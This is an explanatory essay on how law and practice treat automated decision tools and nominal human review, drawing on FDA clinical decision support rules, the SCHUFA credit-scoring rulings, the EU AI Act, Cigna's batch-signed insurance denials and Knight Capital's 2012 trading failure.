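The fourth criterion matters most here. If doctors can see why the software recommends a drug and judge the reasons for themselves, the software is something like a textbook, and the doctor's judgement is the control. Otherwise, they have to take the recommendation on trust.

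The FDA wants the maker to describe the algorithm, its data and its validation results in plain language. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It still counts as a device because the maker hasn't properly disclosed what information the program uses or which variables influenced the recommendation.

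The FDA's 2022 guidance significantly narrowed the exemption proposed in its 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains that, to meet the third criterion, software could no longer give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, or support time-critical decisions. The FDA was concerned that such software would replace a clinician's judgement and make automation bias more likely.

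A January 2026 revision relaxed this. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. The agency also moved its objection to time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore benefit from the new leniency, but it remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

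The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The FDA does not treat software as harmless just because it only advises. Its guidance gives the example of software that analyses a patient's information to detect a condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. The FDA classes this software as a regulated device because it gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision. The guidance isn't binding and the example doesn't name a product, but it describes the kind of job Epic's model does.

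### The case for exemption

A program might warn a doctor that her patient is allergic to the drug she has just prescribed. She can check the allergy in the record within seconds. If the program needed a regulator's approval before release, some patients would be given drugs they're allergic to while the maker waited. A small developer, or a hospital that wrote the program for its own use, might abandon it because approval wasn't worth the expense. The FDA exempts such warnings if the doctor can review their basis, along with similar tools that match patients to guidelines or remind staff about screening.

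The harm from withholding a useful tool is also hard to see. When software gives bad advice, someone may investigate, but no incident report records the patient whom a missing program would have saved. A regulator who hears only about harm from bad advice will tend to be too strict. The proper comparison is with doctors working alone. The unaided neurosurgeons misread more than one scan in six, and on the experiment's figures, withholding the AI would mean about 52 fewer correct readings per thousand.

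Approval by a national regulator may also be the wrong kind of check. The revised Epic model needed a threshold of 14 in one health system and 37 in another to catch the same share of cases. Each system could have found its threshold by testing the model on its own patients, but not from a national approval. Clinicians also have training, a licence and legal duties to their patients, so someone is already responsible for the decision.

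The FDA's critics also make a legal argument. According to King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, the 2022 guidance added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought these conditions were holding back new tools. The concern is reasonable, though it is uncertain how many tools were delayed or abandoned.

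The argument is most convincing for the allergy warning, where the doctor can check the advice against a fact she already trusts. It is weaker for a risk score that combines dozens of measurements, because she has no quick way to tell whether 37 is the right score for her patient.

### Being able to check, and checking

The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so and reject bad advice. The experiments give reason to doubt this. In Dratsch's study, radiologists could see the mammogram, yet even the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In Jabbour's study, clinicians did no better when they were shown an explanation that exposed the model's mistake.

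These experiments may not apply to exempt software, because they used medical images. Software that analyses images fails the first criterion, so the FDA already regulates it. Exempt software deals with things like guidelines and test results, which may be easier to check. The explanations in Jabbour's experiment also highlighted parts of an image, whereas the FDA asks for a description of the data and the validation results, which clinicians might find more useful. The experiments therefore don't prove that the exemption is a mistake, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a competent user makes assurance unnecessary.

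The law doesn't require that proof, because the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable. A program can meet it even if busy doctors accept every recommendation without reading it. The FDA notes that developers may need to test usability in some cases, which leaves a lot of discretion to the companies selling the software. The same gap between being able to review a decision and actually reviewing it appears when doctors sign insurance denials in batches or programmers approve a coding agent's requests.

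A hospital can arrange its own assurance even when the software is exempt from FDA device regulation. It can compare past scores with its own records, as the Michigan team did. Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without doing this. Yet *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools did worse in real-world tests than in Epic's own figures. A hospital can also test its clinicians on known errors, as was done with the nurses and the drug pumps. This test can be small, since Dratsch and colleagues found a serious problem using only 27 radiologists and 12 wrong suggestions.

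## A credit score that decides in practice

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to repay a debt. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores and sells them to banks and other businesses. It groups each person with others who share characteristics with them and assumes the person will behave as the group has. Like the Epic model, the score only informs someone else's decision, since SCHUFA doesn't lend money and can't refuse anyone a loan. But in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that producing such a score can be an automated decision under EU data protection law.

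### The refused loan

According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It would not tell her which facts it had used or how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers make the actual decisions about contracts.

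The lender couldn't have told her much more, because lenders generally receive a score without the details behind it. The lender and SCHUFA, which produced the score, could each attribute the decision to the other.

OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020 because nobody had established that SCHUFA was breaking the German rules on scoring. That reversed the burden of proof, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the GDPR.

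### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU treats it as a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody complains. It applies if three conditions hold:

- There is a decision.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.
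- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

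SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The CJEU thought this reading would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because it had only prepared a decision, even though its score had a significant effect on OQ. She would have no right to learn from SCHUFA how it had reached the score, and the lender would not have that information to give her.

The court closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Article 22 therefore still applies to the score when a person at the bank signs off on the decision but relies heavily on the score.

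The ruling left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law authorises the scoring, so it didn't itself make SCHUFA's business illegal. The Wiesbaden court had doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of a score but not its calculation. Any national law that does authorise scoring must require appropriate statistical methods, correction of inaccurate data, and measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. Those requirements overlap with validation, but the ruling didn't require an independent party to do the checking.

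### How much reliance is "strong"

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took its main fact from the German court in Wiesbaden, which had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU set no percentage for other cases, and a percentage alone could mislead.

Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its loan officers might have refused most of them anyway, since they can see unpaid debts in the file. To measure the score's influence, the bank could give officers the same files with higher scores, much as Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong suggestions. If refusals fell from 97 to 60, the score would be changing 37 outcomes in every 100, whereas a fall to 95 would mean it was changing only two.

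The test also makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. The same score could be a decision when one bank follows it and mere information when another treats it as a minor factor. The agency may not know how each bank uses the score unless its contracts require banks to report this.

A credit agency's errors can also spread as widely as an AI agent's. If 20 banks buy the same score, one false record can lead all of them to deny an applicant a loan. Their loan officers are not independent checks, because they have all received the same wrong score.

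The reasoning also applies outside credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023) reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies. For example, a program that ranks job applicants could be making decisions under Article 22 if the recruiter reads only the top ten applications.

### A right to an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator turned a customer down because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had used an automated assessment and judged her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

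The information it did send her showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation, even though the company had told her nothing more. She went back to court, and the case reached the CJEU.

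In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use them. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

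Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not help clinicians reject bad advice, but a rejected customer is better placed to use an explanation. She knows her own address and debts, and she has a reason to look for mistakes. But an explanation covers only one result. A company could truthfully tell her that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract, even if length of residence is a poor predictor of who pays their phone bill. To find that out, someone has to compare many past scores with what people later paid, as the Michigan team did for sepsis.

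The remedy is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court first found the explanation inadequate.

### Attempts to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, was also reluctant to make that change. Its explanatory note to a compromise text, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes an April draft that kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use. Under that draft, a lender could argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

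That would let an online lender move human review from before a refusal to after it. Applicants could still ask for a person to intervene, but many wouldn't. If one in 50 rejected applicants asked, nobody would review the other 98% of refusals.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start once the European Parliament has a position too. Until Parliament and the member states agree, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

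### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by risk, starting with their purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit scores, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

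- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting loan documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and a personal credit score is a profile. This is true even if a loan officer signs off on the decision, and even though the last condition sounds like SCHUFA's description of its own role.

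The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has most of the duties. It must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs and test for accuracy. It must design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. A lender that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. The lender must also tell applicants that it is using the system, and applicants can demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a person made the final decision.

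The provider of a credit-scoring system checks for itself that the system meets the requirements. It reviews its own documentation and quality management, then signs a declaration of conformity, which is not assurance on its own. No outside body has to examine the system before it goes on sale, although national authorities can investigate later. For systems that banks use, the authority is normally their financial supervisor.

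A provider also decides for itself whether Article 6(3) exempts its system. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed to abolish this registration, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026), but Parliament and the Council kept it. Registration is a modest safeguard, but without it, authorities might never learn which systems providers had exempted.

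The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) reports that the EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A private lender's scoring system that is already in use by 2 December 2027 generally stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early and then change little.

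### One lending tool under five laws

Suppose an agency sells a bank a machine-learning score for loan applicants. The bank could let its software refuse everyone below a cutoff. It could have an officer sign each refusal without reading the file. Or the officer could read the whole file, treat the score as one piece of evidence, and sometimes overrule it. The GDPR, the AI Act, and laws in Britain, California and Colorado would all apply to the automatic refusals, but they differ in how they treat decisions that involve an officer.

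Britain inherited the GDPR and has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. The Act permits such decisions more freely than the EU's rule does. A lender can generally make them if it tells people about them and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This general permission doesn't cover decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

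California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the regulator removed that part in 2025. Businesses that already use covered technology for significant decisions, including loan decisions, must comply by 1 January 2027. Many bank loans will fall outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers.

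Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences important decisions, including lending decisions. To count as a material influence, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. People who receive an adverse decision get an explanation and can correct wrong data and ask for human review. The new law drops the 2024 act's requirement for impact assessments, so Colorado now relies more on rejected applicants to find faults and less on evidence companies gather in advance.

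The table applies each law's test of influence, leaving aside exemptions for particular businesses or types of data.

| Law | Officer signs without reading the file | Officer weighs the whole file | What takes the tool out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered if the bank draws strongly on the score | Not covered, unless the score still largely settles the result | Less reliance on the score |
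| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk | No human signature does |
| UK | Covered | Not covered | Meaningful human involvement |
| California | Covered | Not covered | A reviewer who understands the score, considers other evidence and can change the decision |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered if the score still affects the outcome | Reducing the score to a trivial factor |

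An officer's signature doesn't exempt the tool from any of these laws if the officer isn't meaningfully involved in the decision, but a regulator has to discover that. A bank that believes its officers are meaningfully involved will conclude that the British and Californian rules don't apply to its tool, and it can start using the score without agreement from anyone outside the bank.

### Trivial tools and token reviewers

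The objection to broad tests is that they cover trivial tools. A bank may use one program to check postcodes and another to sort files by arrival time. If its reviewers had to examine both as closely as the credit score, they would have less time for the score.

A test of reliance is also more likely to count an accurate score as a decision than a poor one, because banks have more reason to rely on accurate scores. A bank might avoid the extra duties by going back to its officers' unaided judgement, even if that judgement were worse. But errors in a trusted score are the most likely to go uncorrected. An accurate score may need less correction, but someone has to show that it is accurate, including for the groups it is most likely to misjudge.

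Narrow tests have a different problem, because a token reviewer costs much less than a real one. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applications a day. If officers spend 15 minutes on each, the work takes 250 hours, or more than 30 people working eight-hour days. If they only sign, at 20 seconds each, one person can finish in under six hours. If either kind of review lets the bank avoid the rules, it will be tempted to pay for one officer and describe the signing as real review. The doctors who signed insurance denials in batches also had little time for each case.

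The token reviewer is the more serious problem. Lawmakers can exclude trivial tools by describing what they do, as the AI Act does with narrow procedural tasks, so the postcode checker is excluded whether or not a person signs anything. Describing a real reviewer in a statute is much harder. California's definition is the most specific of the five, yet an officer could have the knowledge and authority it requires and still agree with every score. US bank supervisors avoid this difficulty by expecting banks to manage a model's risks even when a person makes the final decision.

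If human review is to reduce a lender's duties, the lender should have to test whether its officers catch scores known to be wrong, as a hospital could test its nurses. Their rate of agreement with the score would prove little, since officers who agree with 97% of scores may be careless, or the scores may be very good. The GDPR and the British and Californian rules do not require this test before a lender relies on an officer's signature.

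## Insurance denials signed by doctors in batches

In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal they signed, compared with 20 seconds for the hypothetical loan officer. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way. Software picked out the claims to refuse, but a doctor had to sign each refusal, so formally a person made every decision.

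### How PxDx worked

Cigna calls the procedure PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the conditions that justified each one. When a bill arrived, software compared the code for the test with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically. Otherwise the claim went to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed refusals in batches without seeing patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

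Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in 2021 because of bone pain. The test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

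RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* accepts that insurers refuse claims they should pay, but argues that this case is a poor example. One case can't establish an error rate, but this one illustrates an error that comparing codes can't catch, because the evidence that settled the dispute was in the medical record.

Cigna (2023) said that the press had misrepresented PxDx, which it described as a way to pay doctors faster. In a longer reply, Cigna said that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost procedures and paid 94% of the claims automatically. It also said that PxDx was not prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before treatment, because the patient had already received the care. Cigna added that the doctor's office could resubmit the bill with a different code, and that doctors in its network were not supposed to pass the cost on to patients.

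These are real limits on the harm, and the 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's count. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6%, the software handled about five million claims in two months, so even a low refusal rate affected many people.

Cigna also said that PxDx used no algorithms or artificial intelligence, only "simple sorting technology". In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. A fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. But a law that covered only machine learning would probably exclude it, however many people it affected.

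### How many claims a doctor can review

A full-time reviewer works about 320 hours in two months, at 40 hours a week for eight weeks. The table shows the work needed for 300,000 claims.

| Time per claim | Reviewer-hours | Full-time reviewers for two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 seconds, as reported | 100 | Less than one |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | About 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | About 78 |

According to ProPublica, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending one minute reviewing each claim would have taken more than six people working full time.

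Nobody can open and read a file in 1.2 seconds, so a conscientious doctor's best option would be to check a few claims properly and sign the rest unread. She has one minute for a batch of 50. If a proper check takes a minute, she can check one claim per batch and would catch about 2% of the errors on average, even if she never missed one in a claim she checked. If a check takes five minutes, she can check one claim in 250 and would catch about 0.4%. She could do better only if the wrong refusals stood out, for instance because someone had entered an obviously impossible code.

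The doctors would need more information as well as more time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in the lawsuit, Cigna says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. A doctor could use that information to spot an error in the software's matching, but software rarely gets such a simple comparison wrong. It is more likely that the doctor's office sent the wrong code, or that the patient had a good reason for the test that wasn't on Cigna's list. A reviewer usually needs the medical record to find those errors.

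A required approval is a control only if claims wait when the reviewers run out of time. Suppose sixteen reviewers have time to spend one minute on each of 300,000 claims. If 600,000 arrive and the extra ones have to wait, the company sees a backlog and must hire more doctors, pay some claims unreviewed or use the software less. If the reviewers can instead sign faster, they spend half as long on each claim, no backlog forms, and every refusal still carries a doctor's signature. An auditor who checked only for signatures would conclude that the company had followed the procedure.

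Cigna had the information to notice this. According to ProPublica, the company sent medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Some executives questioned whether such quick refusals were legal, but a former official said the company's lawyers approved the idea. Their approval was an internal legal opinion and couldn't show whether the refusals were medically correct.

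Appeals can correct some errors, but Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would stand without further review. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a senior member of Congress, in which she cited an overturn rate of about 80% for certain prior authorization refusals. She suggested that PxDx might be making people pay for care their insurance should cover. That is possible, but the 80% figure comes from a different process and is not an estimate of PxDx's error rate.

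### Whether real review was affordable

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx for Cigna, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. He argued that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unnecessary care. Former executives said that the usual review of a refused claim, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. The tests often cost about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay the claims.

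One of Cigna's own estimates can be used to test Muney's argument. Before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, the company estimated in 2014 that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Full review at $200 a claim would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the savings. But if a doctor costs $200 an hour (an assumed figure), five minutes per claim would have cost about $300,000 a year, leaving most of the savings. Obtaining the medical records would have added to that cost. Muney's argument is strong against full review of every claim, but much weaker against a short review.

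### The lawsuit

Members of Cigna plans sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. They say their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because its doctors used the system and approved or denied the claims.

Judge Dale Drozd held that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

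Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a judge at this stage decides whether a claim is plausible, not whether it is true, so the claims against Cigna remain allegations. Drozd let some plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms and had broken California's unfair competition law. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their other claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills, and they offered no evidence to rebut it.

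Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and says evidence from its files will show that it is inaccurate. By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a similar case in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October plan members asked the court, apparently in the California case, to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. The parties had proposed giving Cigna until January 2027 to respond, and an earlier order set the trial for November 2027. More than three years after the lawsuit began, no court has decided how long the doctors spent or what they read.

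### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He uses "human oversight" to mean human review of individual decisions, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

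He argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. The experiments with radiologists described earlier support this. He concludes that a rule permitting an algorithm as long as a person oversees it lets governments adopt faulty tools with a false sense of security. When a tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

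Green writes about governments but says much of his analysis applies elsewhere, and it fits PxDx fairly well. Van Terheyden's refusal letter named the medical director who signed it but not the people who decided which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test. The director could not have corrected their list by working harder on van Terheyden's claim.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, which would neither ban algorithms nor remove people from decisions. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval.

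An insurer could collect some of that evidence with little work. Independent doctors could spend half an hour reviewing each of 400 randomly chosen refusals, with the full medical records. This would take 200 hours and estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 100 hours signing all 300,000 refusals, which produced no such estimate. Reviewing a sample wouldn't correct the other refusals, but the insurer could use the results to decide whether to change its list.

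One good reply to Green is that a reviewer can be unreliable and still useful. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught many of the software's errors, which is far better than letting the software act alone. But those radiologists looked at every image, and a reviewer can't do the equivalent for a claim in 1.2 seconds.

Both surviving claims in the Cigna lawsuit depend on requirements that a doctor make the decision, one in the plan documents and the other in California law. These requirements gave patients a way to challenge PxDx rather than legitimizing it. But they did so only after journalists obtained internal documents, more than a decade after Cigna adopted the system.

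Green's remedy also has a capacity problem. If a public body had to approve hundreds of algorithms, its members might sign the reports as quickly as the doctors signed refusals. And approval before use can't detect reviewers who stop reading a year later. These objections are reasons to check random samples for as long as the tool is in use, in addition to Green's approval process.

### What US rules require insurers to show

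California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or a licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary (Health and Safety Code section 1367.01(e), quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California). Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, specifies that this professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The bill covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid the law by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI.

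SB 1120 also requires insurers to review a tool's performance periodically and open it to inspection by state regulators. It sets no minimum time for a doctor's review and doesn't require insurers to test whether their doctors catch known errors, so an inspector would have to ask for that evidence. The law's reach is also limited because many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules.

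Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, pays private Medicare Advantage plans to provide coverage. Since 2024, Medicare has required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Medicare officials told the plans that software may assist but that a decision can't rest only on data about other patients. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the plan issues it. The plan must give the patient its reasons and show Medicare's auditors that it follows the rules.

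From 2026, the plans must also publish yearly figures on prior authorization, including how often they refuse requests and how often they reverse a refusal on appeal. Outsiders can use these to find plans with unusual refusal rates, but not to count the wrong refusals that nobody appealed.

In January 2026, Medicare began its own trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in six states, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It applies to selected services in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly. Private contractors use software to assess requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Medicare pays the contractors a share of the spending they prevent and adjusts the payment based on quality measures.

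That payment gives the contractors a reason to refuse care. Cigna says its medical directors had no such incentive and the savings from PxDx went to its clients. A wrong refusal could also do more damage under WISeR than under PxDx, because it can delay treatment instead of leaving a patient with a bill afterwards. To find out whether the trial had worked, Medicare would need doctors with no share in the savings to re-examine a random sample of the refusals, including those nobody appealed. Lower spending would not show this, since wrong refusals also save money.

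## A trading program that sent millions of unintended orders

On 1 August 2012, software at the broker Knight Capital sent orders to US stock markets without anyone having to sign off on them. Knight's trades, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In 45 minutes that morning, one of its programs bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares by mistake, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, investigated and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

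The program, SMARS, was conventional software. It did no learning and followed rules that programmers had written, so a law about AI agents would not have covered it. But it could trade without anyone's approval, which is why a small installation mistake became so expensive.

### A missed server and a reused flag

SMARS received customers' orders from Knight's other systems, split them into smaller orders where necessary, and sent those to exchanges. For example, it might fill an order for 1,000 shares by sending ten orders for 100 each, and then stop.

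An old feature of SMARS, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

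In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that handled small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace an old feature called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new feature on servers with the new code, but it started Power Peg on any server with only the old code.

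On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code on its eight SMARS servers, a few at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The exchange's programme began on 1 August. At about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's systems started sending a group of staff automatic emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

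Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent a rapid stream of orders for each customer order, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the program was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, a natural response to a fault that appears on a new feature's first day. But the Power Peg code was still on those servers, so further customer orders started it there too.

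By the time Knight stopped the program, 212 small customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

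### Ten million dollars a minute

The SEC's figures work out to about 1,500 trades a second and a loss of about $10 million a minute. The average loss per trade was about $115. In terms of the harm formula from the first section, the harm per error was modest, but the action rate was very high and no review caught any of the errors.

The remaining factor in the formula is time until detection, but for software this fast it should be the time until someone stops the program. Senior staff at Knight detected a problem early, when they saw large positions building up as the market opened. They could not tell what was causing it, because the trades were collecting in an account that held several kinds of positions. Their main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, and it lagged when volumes were high. It also didn't display Knight's limits or send automatic alerts, so the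 person watching had to know the limits by heart.

Having a person approve each order would not have been practical either, so the check had to be automatic. Even at the 1.2 seconds per signature reported at Cigna, 4 million approvals would take more than 1,300 hours.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could automatically stop orders. At the average pace of that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar of its unwanted positions, so at the same rate it would have lost about $140,000 on $2 million. A working limit might have let the positions grow somewhat larger, since orders already on their way to an exchange can still trade, but the loss would have been a tiny fraction of the actual $460 million.

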